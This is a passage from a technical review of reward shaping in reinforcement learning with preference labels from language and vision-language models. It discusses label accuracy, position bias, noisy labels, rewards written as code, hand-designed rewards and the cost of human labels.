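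If the researchers repeated a question with the images in the same order, Ovis2 would probably choose the second image again, so more votes would not help. Swapping the images does help, because a model that always picks the second image then prefers each image once. The answers split evenly, so the theorem applies and the two scores move together. The bias favors a position regardless of which state is shown there, so the order of the images determines whether the score model receives consistent or inconsistent errors about the states.

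The published totals also show how accurate Ovis2 was apart from its position bias. When it prefers the same image in both orders, it chooses the first position exactly once. It chose the first position only 639 times in the window task, so it preferred the same image in both orders for at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images, or 13%. On every other pair, it gave one right answer and one wrong one. To reach 54.7% accuracy overall, it must have been right on at least about 90% of the pairs where it was consistent. Labels with near-chance accuracy overall can therefore include a small number that are highly accurate, which may explain why these labels still helped agents learn the window task.

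In the drawer task, by contrast, the same calculation gives at most 567 pairs with the same answer in both orders, and Ovis2 was right about fewer than 40% of them. Swapping the images would remove the order bias, but most of the remaining labels would be wrong.

#### What the bias does to the potential

During training, VLM-PBRS queries the VLM about each pair in only one order, but it draws the pairs at random, so the better image is equally likely to be in either position. Müller and Kudenko point out that conflicting labels for similar pairs then pull the scores towards one another. They consider this harmless because they think only the order of the shaping rewards matters when the task reward is sparse.

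Because of the discount factor, a flattened potential can rank every state correctly and still penalise an agent for small steps in the right direction. If the scores are all close to zero, the potentials are all close to 0.45, and at γ = 0.99 a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.0045 earns a penalty.

Müller and Kudenko also tried a different loss function, the mean absolute error, which is more robust to random label errors in other settings. It made little difference on the four tabletop tasks. They suggest this may be because the errors came mainly from the position bias and were not random.

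Other models besides Ovis2 show order bias, and it can favour the earlier position. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best image from a small set for each of 300 prompts. It picked the first image in 44.8% of its answers, compared with the 27.8% expected without order bias, and it changed its choice on 54% of the prompts when the order changed. On the prompts where it chose the same image in every order, its advantage over random choice was 0.123, compared with 0.047 across all prompts.

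A simple filter is to show the model each pair in both orders and keep only the labels that agree. For Ovis2 on the window task, this would discard at least 87% of the pairs.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Müller and Kudenko tested how inaccurate the labels can get before the method fails. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the correct ranking and reversed each label with a fixed probability. They used the door task and trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. At 0% accuracy, every label was wrong, so the potential tended to rise as the robot moved away from its goal.

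More accurate labels led to faster learning, and shaping clearly sped up learning when at least 60% of them were right. When fewer than half were right, the agents tended to do worse at first than agents without shaping. But even with no correct labels, they went on to learn the task because they still received the task reward for an open door.

The experiment covers a narrower range of mistakes than its accuracy levels suggest. At 70%, the errors are random and independent, so they shrink the fitted gaps without reversing them, and the score model can average out much of the noise. The errors are fully consistent only at 0%. A real model is more likely to be right about most of a task and consistently wrong about one part of it. It might always rank a gripper pressed against the wrong side of the door above a gripper near the handle. The experiment doesn't include this kind of error, which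 would create a false peak in an otherwise good potential. The peak wouldn't change the optimal policies, but the agent might take a long time to leave it.

#### Why wrong labels beat no shaping

After the slow start, all the shaped agents, even those whose labels were all wrong, outperformed the agents with the task reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may make exploration more efficient even when it points away from the goal.

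A plausible explanation is that the shaping reward encourages exploration. The potential in VLM-PBRS is always positive before the episode ends, so an agent that stays in a state with a potential of 0.45 receives 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45, or −0.0045, at every step. If its value estimates start near zero, the actions it has tried look slightly worse than those it hasn't, so it tries something new. Wiewiora's equivalence supports this explanation because a potential of 0.45 works like starting every estimate 0.45 higher, though this is only suggestive for an agent that uses neural networks. A constant potential of 0.45 would have the same effect without any labels, and training some agents with one would show how much of the benefit depends on the labels' content.

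The shaped agents' advantage may also come from their smaller replay memory. They stored their last 200,000 moves, while the agents with only the task reward stored up to 1,000,000. In a smaller memory, old and useless moves drop out sooner, so the first successes make up a larger share of what the agent learns from, which could speed up learning after a lucky success. Because the two groups differed in both memory size and shaping, the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the wrong labels.

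The same doubt applies to the results with real labels on the drawer and door tasks, where the shaped agents did slightly better than the unshaped ones even though Ovis2's labels were no better than chance. The evidence that poor labels do no lasting harm is stronger than the evidence that they help.

### Where the mistakes fall

Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can have very different effects, depending on which pairs are wrong. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares the mistakes of three Qwen2.5-VL models with random mistakes at the same rate. The agents in that study received a learned reward directly, without shaping.

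In the pole-balancing task, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, misranked 45.8% of the pairs. Agents trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for agents trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images. Misranking two almost equally good states does little harm as long as the reward still separates good states from bad ones.

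The 32-billion-parameter model misranked only 7% of the pairs, but its mistakes did more harm than random ones, with a return of −158 compared with −22 for random mistakes. In a task where a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, even the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was wrong 29.6% of the time, and no agent learned the task from any model's labels. The researchers trained only one agent per condition for the larger models, so these comparisons could easily come out differently in another run.

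They also simulated annotators whose mistakes cluster in particular places, training five agents per condition. On the running robot HalfCheetah, with 30% of the labels wrong, the average return was 473 when the errors fell at random and 182 when they fell on the pairs the reward model scored most closely. These agents used RIME, a method that removes or reverses labels that strongly contradict the current reward model. It can catch many random errors, but a wrong label on a pair the model scores almost equally doesn't stand out.

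Confusing similar states does little harm when the agent receives the score itself as its reward, because the two scores should be almost equal anyway. It matters more when the reward is the change in score between consecutive states, which are usually very similar. If vision-language models make most of their mistakes on similar images, their errors will fall mostly on the comparisons this reward depends on. Lin and colleagues' method is more vulnerable because it has the model compare consecutive states directly, while VLM-PBRS mostly compares images that are further apart.

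### What newer models can do

The accuracies that Lin and colleagues measured are now mainly of historical interest, because models have become much better at ranking states described in text. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, correctly ranked all 100 pairs of trajectories on a ten-by-ten grid. Several small Qwen2.5 models did poorly on the same task because they miscounted how often the agent had been at the goal. In a sample answer, ChatGPT wrote a short program to do the counting. Zhao and colleagues' average of 92.5% for text-based household and science tasks also suggests that current models rank states in text well when the differences are clear.

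Images remain harder to rank. Chen and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on ten tasks, from pole balancing to Minecraft, with 100 pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best overall, with an average of 82% and a range of 70% to 91% across tasks. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks. The correct answers were split evenly between two options, so a model that always gave the same answer would also score 50%.

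*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on videos of real robots. Each model scored the progress shown in a video from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the better of two videos of the same task received the higher score.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 30.0% |
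| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 76.1% | 19.3% |
| RoboReward 4B | 82.4% | 8.6% |
| RoboReward 8B | 85.5% | 11.4% |

The last column shows how often a model labeled the same video a failure under one wording of the task and a success under another with the same meaning. These rewordings described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. Contradictions were rarer when the researchers only replaced words with synonyms.

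The synonym test also shows that consistency is a poor measure of accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on only 5% of the videos, but its average scores were off by about one point on the five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash contradicted itself on 27%, yet its average scores were off by only about 0.7 points. Averaging scores over several wordings would probably help Gemini more than Claude, because it reduces variation but not a steady bias. When Jeung and colleagues averaged scores over five rewordings for five models, contradictions and errors both fell, but neither disappeared.

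Larger models and models that reason before answering were not reliably more stable. The two RoboReward models did better on both measures despite being much smaller than most of the others, probably because their developers trained them specifically to score robot videos. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced them, found that the 8-billion-parameter version was the most accurate of 22 models, and that agents performed better when trained with reward models that were more accurate on recorded videos.

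Later specialised models perform similarly. *Grana* (2026) reports Kendall's tau rank correlations of 0.688 for its own model and 0.655 for an earlier one, RoboMeter, on a test of ordering failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there were no ties, the models ranked about 84% and 83% of the pairs correctly.

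These robot tests compare whole videos, and one attempt may succeed where the other fails. So a model that ranks 85% of such pairs correctly may well do worse on the small differences between one moment and the next. Newer general models may do better than those in the table, which date from 2025 and early 2026.

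## Performance against hand-designed rewards and learned scores paid directly

Labels from a language model are worth collecting only if agents learn better from them than from the alternatives. One alternative is to write a dense reward by hand, and another is to use the learned score itself as the reward instead of the changes in it. Three studies compare these options, one for single agents, one for teams of agents and one for robot arms seen through a camera.

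### Score differences for a single agent

Lin and colleagues trained agents with PPO on their three grid worlds and on three simulated robots: the cart with a pole, an arm that reaches for a target and the one-legged hopper. In each task they compared three rewards, with five training runs for each. The rewards were the environment's default reward, the score from a score model, and differences in the same model's score.

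In the grid worlds, agents rewarded with score differences generally learned fastest and reached the highest returns when the labels came from GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or a program that knew the correct ranking. With single labels from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, agents did not learn to get through a locked door, whether the reward was the score difference or the score itself.

The default reward in these grids is a weak baseline, because the agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal. Beating it shows that the score contains useful hints, but a few hand-written bonuses might have done as well. Lin and colleagues didn't test tuned bonuses like those Wang and colleagues used in DoorKey.

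On the robot tasks, where the default rewards are dense, the advantage of score differences nearly disappears. On the reaching task, score differences beat the direct reward and did about as well as the default. On the hopper, they did slightly better with labels from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, but the direct reward did better with labels from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B. Lin and colleagues blame their prompt, which asked about speed. Score differences can also leave a robot with credit for falling at full speed, which may have contributed.

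#### The step penalty

Lin and colleagues found that both kinds of learned reward needed a time penalty in the grid with one locked door, and that the direct reward was far more sensitive to the penalty's size. They trained three agents at each setting.

They also tried multiplying the reward on step t by a factor such as 0.99ᵗ. The factor of 0.99 worked well for score differences without tuning, but the direct reward needed further adjustment.

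This may be because the extra discount gives the agent a stronger reason to raise its score soon, but does little to weaken the direct reward's incentive to linger in good states. If the agent already discounts by 0.99 per step, the extra factor brings this to about 0.98. A rise in score on the 20th step then counts for 0.68 of its size instead of 0.83, and one on the 100th step for 0.14 instead of 0.37. With the direct reward, receiving 0.9 on every step still adds up to about 45 at a discount of 0.98, far more than a single reward of 1 for entering the goal.

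Lin and colleagues suggest that people who use score differences could drop the penalty and rely on discounting. Their main experiments don't test this, because nearly all of them kept the penalty.

### Several agents and one team reward

When agents work as a team and share a reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. This is the *credit assignment* problem. Suppose two agents have to trigger two switches to open a door, and both get a reward of 1 whenever either triggers a switch. If one agent learns to trigger both, its teammate gets just as much reward by standing still, and the team takes longer than it needs to.

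Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapted score differences to this problem in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*. In their method, LCA, a language model ranks each pair of states once per agent, from that agent's point of view, and each agent's reward is the change in its own score. If one agent helps the team while another hinders it, the helpful agent gains reward and the other loses some. Agents with the same role can share a score model.

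As an exception to the formula, the method gives an agent 0 when it stays still, even if a teammate's move has changed its score, so gains and losses no longer cancel. If a teammate's move lowers a waiting agent's score from 2 to 1, the agent loses nothing, but it gets 1 if it later brings the score back to 2.

The prompts contain a lot of human knowledge. For the two switches, the prompt instructs the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action, so that an agent isn't rewarded for changing its plan whenever its teammate wavers. In another task, Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims and the other clears rubble, some of which blocks the way to a victim. The prompt for this task lists which pieces of rubble block which passages.

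The researchers tested LCA on these two tasks and on Pistonball, in which five pistons move up and down to push a ball from right to left. They trained three runs per condition and compared LCA with three kinds of baseline:

- the team reward alone
- the team reward plus 1 for the agent that personally triggers a switch, clears rubble or heals a victim (Pistonball has no obvious reward of this kind)
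- QMIX and VDN, two algorithms that learn to divide the team's value among its members

With labels from GPT-4o, LCA agents reached the best possible return in the switch task within 250,000 steps, faster and with less variation than the baselines. In Victim-Rubble they reached it within 210,000 steps. Even labels from the small Llama-3.1 8B were good enough there, though they failed in the switch task. In Pistonball the baselines learned almost nothing in 18,000 steps, while agents with labels from either of two Llama models learned the best policy. Agents learned more slowly from GPT-4o's labels because GPT-4o had trouble with the physics of the pistons.

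These short training runs favour LCA because the experiments stopped before QMIX and VDN start to learn much faster, which happens after a few hundred thousand steps. The learning algorithms also differed. LCA trained each agent with an independent version of PPO, while the runs with hand-written rewards used MAPPO, a version of PPO designed for teams.

The hand-written individual rewards were also sparse. An agent got a reward of 1 for triggering a switch but nothing for walking towards it. When the researchers replaced the language model with a ranking rule written by a person and kept the rest of the method, agents reached the best return in all three tasks. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from giving each agent its own dense reward, whether a person or a language model supplies the rankings. In Victim-Rubble, GPT-4o's labels worked slightly better than the human rule. The rule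 always sent the agent to the blocking rubble first, even when the agent was standing next to another piece that it would have to come back for.

### Exact shaping for robot arms

Müller and Kudenko tested VLM-PBRS on four tabletop tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. Agents trained for a million steps, with five runs per condition, on one of four rewards:

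- the task reward alone, which is 1 for every step on which the object is in place
- a hand-designed dense reward that uses exact positions from the simulator to encourage moving the gripper to the object and the object to its goal
- VLM-PBRS
- RL-VLM-F, an earlier method from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, which pays the learned score directly, here with the task reward added

They measured each agent's discounted return under the task reward, so an agent that finishes sooner gets a better result.

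With the task reward alone, runs that reached the goal by chance quickly learned the best policy, but many never reached it and ended with a return of zero. VLM-PBRS did better on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the drawer and door tasks. On the button and window tasks, all its runs came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. It learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen.

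RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it held agents back on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. An example with made-up scores shows how a wrong score can do this even when the agent also gets the task reward. Suppose the score model gives 0.9 to hovering beside the button, but only 0.1 to each of the 30 steps needed to press it and to the pressed button itself. At γ = 0.99, hovering forever earns a discounted total of 90. Pressing the button earns only about 84, from 0.1 per step before the press and 1.1 per step afterwards, when the agent also gets a task reward of 1. With exact shaping, the same scores could slow the agent down but could not make hovering the better policy.

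#### Why VLM-PBRS won on the button task

VLM-PBRS beat the hand-designed reward on the button task, even with inaccurate labels. This is probably because the hand-designed reward isn't potential-based, so the policy that maximizes it may not be the one that presses the button soonest. Müller and Kudenko give this explanation but don't say which term of the reward is at fault. The agents trained with VLM-PBRS were still optimizing the task reward, which is what the experiment measured.

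The comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the vision-language model giving better hints than the human designers or from the potential-based form. Turning the dense formula into a potential and adding it to the task reward would separate these explanations. The agents with the dense reward also had the larger replay memory that makes the comparison with the unshaped agents hard to interpret.

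A dense reward without such a flaw usually outperforms VLM-PBRS, and did so by a wide margin on the drawer and door tasks. The dense reward is complete from the first step, whereas VLM-PBRS has to learn its potential during training. It also uses exact distances, while the vision-language model works from a fixed camera's flat image, in which the gripper's distance from a handle may be impossible to judge.

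More labels would probably not close the gap. On the four tabletop tasks, agents learned about equally well with 10, 20 or 40 labels per round, and clearly worse only with 5. With at least 10 labels per round, the quality of the labels seems to matter more than their number.

### Stronger versions of the direct reward

Müller and Kudenko tested a weaker version of RL-VLM-F than the original. They used small models, asked for the comparison and the label in one prompt, and left the robot visible in the images. In the original, Wang, Sun and colleagues used Gemini Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for a seventh. They first asked the model to describe and compare the images, then put its answer in a second prompt that asked for the label. This worked better than a single prompt on three of the four tasks where they tried both. In the Meta-World tasks, they also made the robot transparent to focus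 the model on the object.

With this set-up, the direct reward worked well without any task reward. Wang, Sun and colleagues trained five runs on each of seven tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. As an upper bound, they fitted a second score to perfect labels computed from the reward that each benchmark's designers had written. Agents trained with the model's labels matched or beat this upper bound on every task except folding a cloth.

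On one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, they did better than the agents with perfect labels. The researchers suspect the cause is the benchmark's reward, which includes a term for grasping the cube, even though a robot can push the cube without grasping it. The result doesn't show an advantage over training directly on hand-designed rewards, because both groups learned from preference labels and no agent received the designers' dense reward itself.

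The same study also asked the model to score each image from 0 to 1 instead of comparing images, and this did worse on every task. In the drawer task, the fitted reward stayed at zero, probably because the model had given most images a 0. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a later method, ERL-VLM, gets better results from ratings than from comparisons, so how the model is asked may matter as much as whether it gives ratings or comparisons.

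Chen and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with hand-designed rewards and proposed a successor, VLM-AR3L. Half of VLM-AR3L's reward is the state's score, and the other half comes from the comparison network that solved RingWorld. Both methods and the hand-designed reward reached 100% success on six tasks with simple physics or robots. Their results differed on four Minecraft tasks.

| Minecraft task | Success reward only | Hand-designed dense reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
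|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 84% | 99% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 38% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 15% | 58% | 29% | 52% |

The hand-designed reward beat the direct score on three of the four tasks. VLM-AR3L was far ahead on milking a cow and roughly matched the hand-designed reward on two other tasks. Each figure averages only three runs, with the best checkpoint of each run tested on five episodes, and some standard errors exceed 30 percentage points.

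In an additional experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the comparison network with differences between state scores, and agents did worse. Their explanation is that the difference is unreliable if either state's score is. The score model's values along the same expert demonstration also changed greatly between 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. Lin and colleagues avoid such shifts by fitting the score once, before the agent starts to learn, so the worse performance may not carry over to their method.

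### What hand-designed rewards offer

A hand-designed reward formula contains no labelling errors. It can express the wrong aim, but anyone who can read it can look for the mistake. For example, before training, a reader could have spotted the bonus for each step in the reward code that taught an agent to walk in circles. A score model is a neural network, so its errors can't be found by reading it. Wang, Sun and colleagues had to plot their learned reward along successful attempts to find that it was noisy and repeatedly dipped while the robot was making progress.

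A formula can also use *privileged* information, meaning measurements that a simulator provides but a camera doesn't, such as exact positions. This helps only if those measurements capture what matters for the task. To write a formula for folding a cloth, a designer would have to track many points on the fabric, and the relevant points can change from one folding task to the next.

The main drawback of hand-designed rewards is the tuning they need, which putting a hand-written formula into potential-based form can reduce. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed. A basic reward covered the task and penalised problems such as excessive force. They added hints for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.6 metres and keeping the legs symmetrical. They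 compared the basic reward alone, the basic reward plus the hints' values, and the basic reward plus the changes in those values, with ten runs each.

Performance was similar with potential-based hints, direct hints and no hints. The potential-based hints gave slightly faster learning and slightly higher returns, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. Results varied much less between runs with potential-based hints, with a variance of 0.946 compared with 1.905 for direct hints and 2.025 for no hints.

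The clearest benefit of potential-based hints was that performance changed little when each hint's weight was multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. With large direct hints, the robot followed the hint but ran less well, most of all when the hint was to stay upright, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, direct hints kept the robot at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested 0.6, while the potential-based version averaged 0.639 metres and earned more of the basic reward.

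These weren't exact shaping terms. Discounting the potential made learning unstable, so Jeon and colleagues left γ out and gave up policy invariance. The loss is small, because the undiscounted difference in potential equals an exact shaping term plus 1 − γ times the direct hint. At their discount factor of 0.99, that extra part is a hundredth of the direct hint. Even at ten times the weight, its lasting influence is only a tenth of the direct hint's at the original weight.

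The hints in this study came from people, but the same argument applies to a potential fitted to a language model's labels. If the designer also has a task reward, the scale of the score should need less tuning when the score is used as a potential than when it is used as a direct reward.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward as a program instead of comparing states. According to Wang and colleagues, two systems published in 2024 established this approach. Eureka searches through hundreds of candidate programs by training agents on them in fast simulators, and Text2Reward writes dense reward code from a description of the task and a compact summary of the environment. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had a vision-language model write the program, so the model did not have to be queried throughout training. They report that such code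 can train agents better than the original sparse reward.

Code keeps some of the advantages of a hand-written formula, since people can read it and it treats the same state the same way every time. But the program needs access to the right variables, and the model has to interpret them correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested how often this goes wrong by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for a range of tasks. In one condition, they used its first attempt. In another, they trained an agent for 500 episodes, showed the model its code, the results and a list of common faults, and let it revise the code up to three times. The table shows average success over ten runs on five of their grid tasks.

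| Task | Goal reward only | First attempt | Revised code | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revised code did much better than the human's reward on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to search rooms along a corridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no extra reward. First-attempt programs on DoorKey either worked almost perfectly or hardly worked, a split that can't be seen in their average. Wang and colleagues trained several agents on each of several programs and attributed about 96% of the variation in success to the choice of program, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%.

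The two most common faults were *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing, and misreading the environment's interface, for example mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Interface errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

Most of the benefit of revision may come from the list of faults. On KeyCorridor, agents reached 11.5% when the model was given its results without the list, and 70.7% when it was given the list without a diagnosis of its own code. In a later test, the model was given the same list and full interface description for its first attempt. Revision then gave no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons across two tasks and three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5. Writing several programs and keeping the best one was also competitive.

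Müller and Kudenko cite a 2025 study in which Klissarov and colleagues compared several ways to get rewards from language models. Reward models fitted to a language model's preferences worked best. Rewards written as code captured the task fairly well but needed a useful symbolic description of the environment. The learned rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

#### Letting the model choose only the potential

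Reward flooding can't happen in the same way if a program may reward only changes in a potential. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses this restriction. A person writes components that measure progress in a cooperative foraging game, such as how much food the agents have collected, how close they are to more food and how well they have divided up the targets. The potential is a weighted average of these components. The language models can set the weights, the overall strength and a general emphasis such as early exploration, but they can't add components.

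One model diagnoses problems in training and another proposes new settings. The program then trains a short branch with each proposal and one with no change, and adopts a proposal only if its branch clearly beats the unchanged one on the original sparse reward.

On the hardest map, with three agents and four food items, LLM-ALSO reached a peak return of 0.98 with MAPPO. The peak was 0.75 with the sparse reward, 0.84 with a fixed potential, and 0.85 with a potential that a single model chose at the start. With QMIX on the same map, every method did very poorly, and LLM-ALSO peaked at only 0.10. On easier maps, most methods eventually reached the maximum, so they differed mainly in how quickly they got there.

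For a final run of 2.05 million steps, the program's search trains candidates and branches for about 9.3 million steps. Agents with only the sparse reward get no comparable extra training. When a branch wins, the program also keeps the agent trained in it, so part of the gain could come from selecting lucky runs. One comparison on a medium-sized map controls for much of this. A version with the same search but only one language model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.32 for the full method and 0.23 for the sparse reward.

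Wu and colleagues don't claim policy invariance, because their potential also depends on a record of past events, such as failed attempts to collect food. People still have to invent the components, so this approach saves more work in tuning a potential than in designing one.

### Small tasks and few runs

Three to five runs can show a large effect but not a modest one. If two rewards are equally good, the chance that every run with one beats every run with the other is 2 in 20 (10%) with three runs each, and 2 in 252 (about 0.8%) with five. Even when this happens in one of the three-run experiments, it is therefore weak evidence by itself, although agreement across several tasks makes it stronger. A wide gap between the averages adds less evidence than it seems to, because agents on sparse-reward tasks tend to either solve the task or fail completely, so one lucky run can change the average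 a lot.

Wang and colleagues' averages varied widely when they reran their method. Their revised code averaged 86.7% on KeyCorridor over ten runs. When they repeated the method at its default settings for other experiments, with three to five runs each time, they got averages of 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%.

The five runs in Lin and colleagues' main experiments are also not fully independent, because the researchers fitted one score model for each language model and task and trained all five agents on it. The runs show how much results vary between agents but not how much they would vary with a new set of labels. The same applies to the three runs in the team experiments. In Wang and colleagues' DoorKey experiments, results depended far more on the reward function than on the training run. If that is also true of score models, Lin and colleagues' error bars are too narrow. VLM-PBRS doesn't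 have this problem, because each run collects its own labels and trains its own score model.

The experiments support the claim that a potential or score difference from a reasonably accurate model can teach agents tasks that they rarely learn from a sparse reward. The evidence that score differences work better than the direct reward is weaker. It is most convincing in the grid worlds, while on the hopper with poor labels the direct reward does better. None of the three main studies shows a general advantage over a well-designed dense reward.

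The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. A person can write a good dense reward for a grid with a key and a door in a few minutes, so a language model saves little work there. It would be most useful for tasks where a good reward is hard to write by hand, such as handling cloth or playing Minecraft. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Müller and Kudenko tested their methods on such tasks. Chen and colleagues did, but their best results came from a network that compares two observations directly, and no potential can fully replace such a network.

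## Compared with human preference labels

Lin and colleagues used language models mainly to save human effort. The argument for doing so is that human labels are expensive, a model's labels are cheap and good enough, and people contribute nothing else of value when they label. A model's labels are certainly cheap now. Whether the other claims hold depends on the task and on how the designer turns labels into a reward.

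### What human labels cost

The best-known figures come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games by asking people to compare video clips one to two seconds long. They collected 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each, and the computing for a run with that many labels cost about $25.

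At that rate, human labels for the methods in the earlier sections would not have cost much.

| Labels needed | Number | Human time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, one robot task | 1,000 | 1 hour | $7 |
| Lin and colleagues, two locked doors | 6,000 | 6 hours | $43 |
| The same pairs, ten answers each | 60,000 | 60 hours | $432 |
| VLM-PBRS, one run | about 5,000 | 5 hours | $36 |
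| VLM-PBRS, seven tasks with five runs each | about 175,000 | 175 hours | $1,260 |

These are rough estimates. Two consecutive states of a robot look almost the same, so people might take longer to compare them than they took to compare clips, and many annotators earn more than the minimum wage. Still, one person could probably have labelled any one of Lin and colleagues' tasks in a day or two. The saving becomes substantial when researchers repeat every question or collect new labels for every run.

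Human labellers are also less convenient than a model, because a learned reward works best if labels keep arriving during training. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the beginning of training, the reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Progress on their hopping robot was also uneven because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. VLM-PBRS uses 20 labels every 4,000 steps. A person could answer each batch in under two minutes but would have to be on call for the next one.

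Human labels cost far more when the annotator has to read. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that having a person compare two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.67, based on an average of 304 words for the post and summaries together and Google's annotation price of about $0.11 per 50 words. This estimate is over 90 times the cost of one of Christiano and colleagues' labels, and it excludes the cost of training annotators.

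#### Asking fewer questions

Researchers can also save money by choosing their questions well. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. Their method tracks many reward models that could explain the answers so far and picks the question whose answer should best distinguish them.

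Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. One gives clip A a 90% chance of winning a comparison and the other gives it 10%. The human's answer then provides about 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both models give clip A a 50% chance, the answer provides no such information, because neither result would favour one model over the other.

In Zhou and Biyik's tests, their method needed no more labels than the alternatives and ran faster. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler rule, choosing the clips on which their reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

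### What a model's labels cost

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06, about a tenth of the price of a human label. This included asking twice, with the summaries in both orders, to offset order bias. In *HRLAIF* (2024), GPT-3.5 labelled nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, while having three people compare a single pair cost ¥6.3.

However, $0.06 was about eight times what a human comparison of two video clips cost in 2017, so a language model was not necessarily cheaper than human annotators for control tasks with short clips.

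Prices have since fallen. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) trained an agent to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction, using labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each run used about 20,000 labels, at a reported cost of $0.10 to $0.20. This looks too low, since it allows only 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per label, and the paper's sample description of a single traffic scene is longer than that. Even at ten times the reported cost, a run would cost only $1 to $2, while 20,000 human labels at Christiano and colleagues' rate would cost about $144 and take 20 hours.

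The model answered that it was unsure or saw no difference for 44% of the pairs, and the program discarded them. Discarding that many answers from human annotators would waste almost nine hours of work, but the model is so cheap that the loss hardly matters.

### The work people still do

When a model does all the labelling, people still have to prepare the questions and check the answers. In the traffic study, people wrote the objectives, the overall goal and a template that turns the simulator's readings into text. The template describes the lights and the traffic in each lane. It also gives the number of vehicles that passed through the junction, which the agent should raise, and the amount of carbon they emitted, which it should lower.

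Writing that template already involves much of the work of designing a reward. The researchers compared their method with weighted sums of the same two quantities, using nine different weights. The best weighted sum gave similar traffic flow and slightly lower emissions, about 60 grams of carbon per second compared with about 65 for their method. In this task, using the language model mainly removed the need to search for a good weight.

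Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt for each task, tuned the training settings of the score models and the agents by hand, and used different score networks for different tasks. In their work on teams, they explain that when a task has no written goal, the designer can look at one successful attempt and describe the states in which the team reward was not zero. This saves effort only if somebody has already written a team reward that marks the important steps.

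*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) avoids describing states by using messages that NetHack already displays, such as "The door opens." These messages appear on 10% to 20% of the game's screens, and Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of them. Few environments provide such messages. The researchers also had to set low values of the learned reward to zero and shrink the reward each time a message recurred in an episode.

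Motif also depended indirectly on a hand-designed reward, the game score, even when an agent trained only on Motif's reward and never received the score itself. The pairs of messages that Llama 2 compared came from games played by agents that had trained for up to a billion steps to maximise that score.

Finally, someone has to check the labels. Lin and colleagues could measure label accuracy only in the grid worlds, because they had no correct ranking for the robot tasks. For a new task, a person can label a random sample and compare. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, a sample of 100 pairs gives an estimate with a standard error of

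√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

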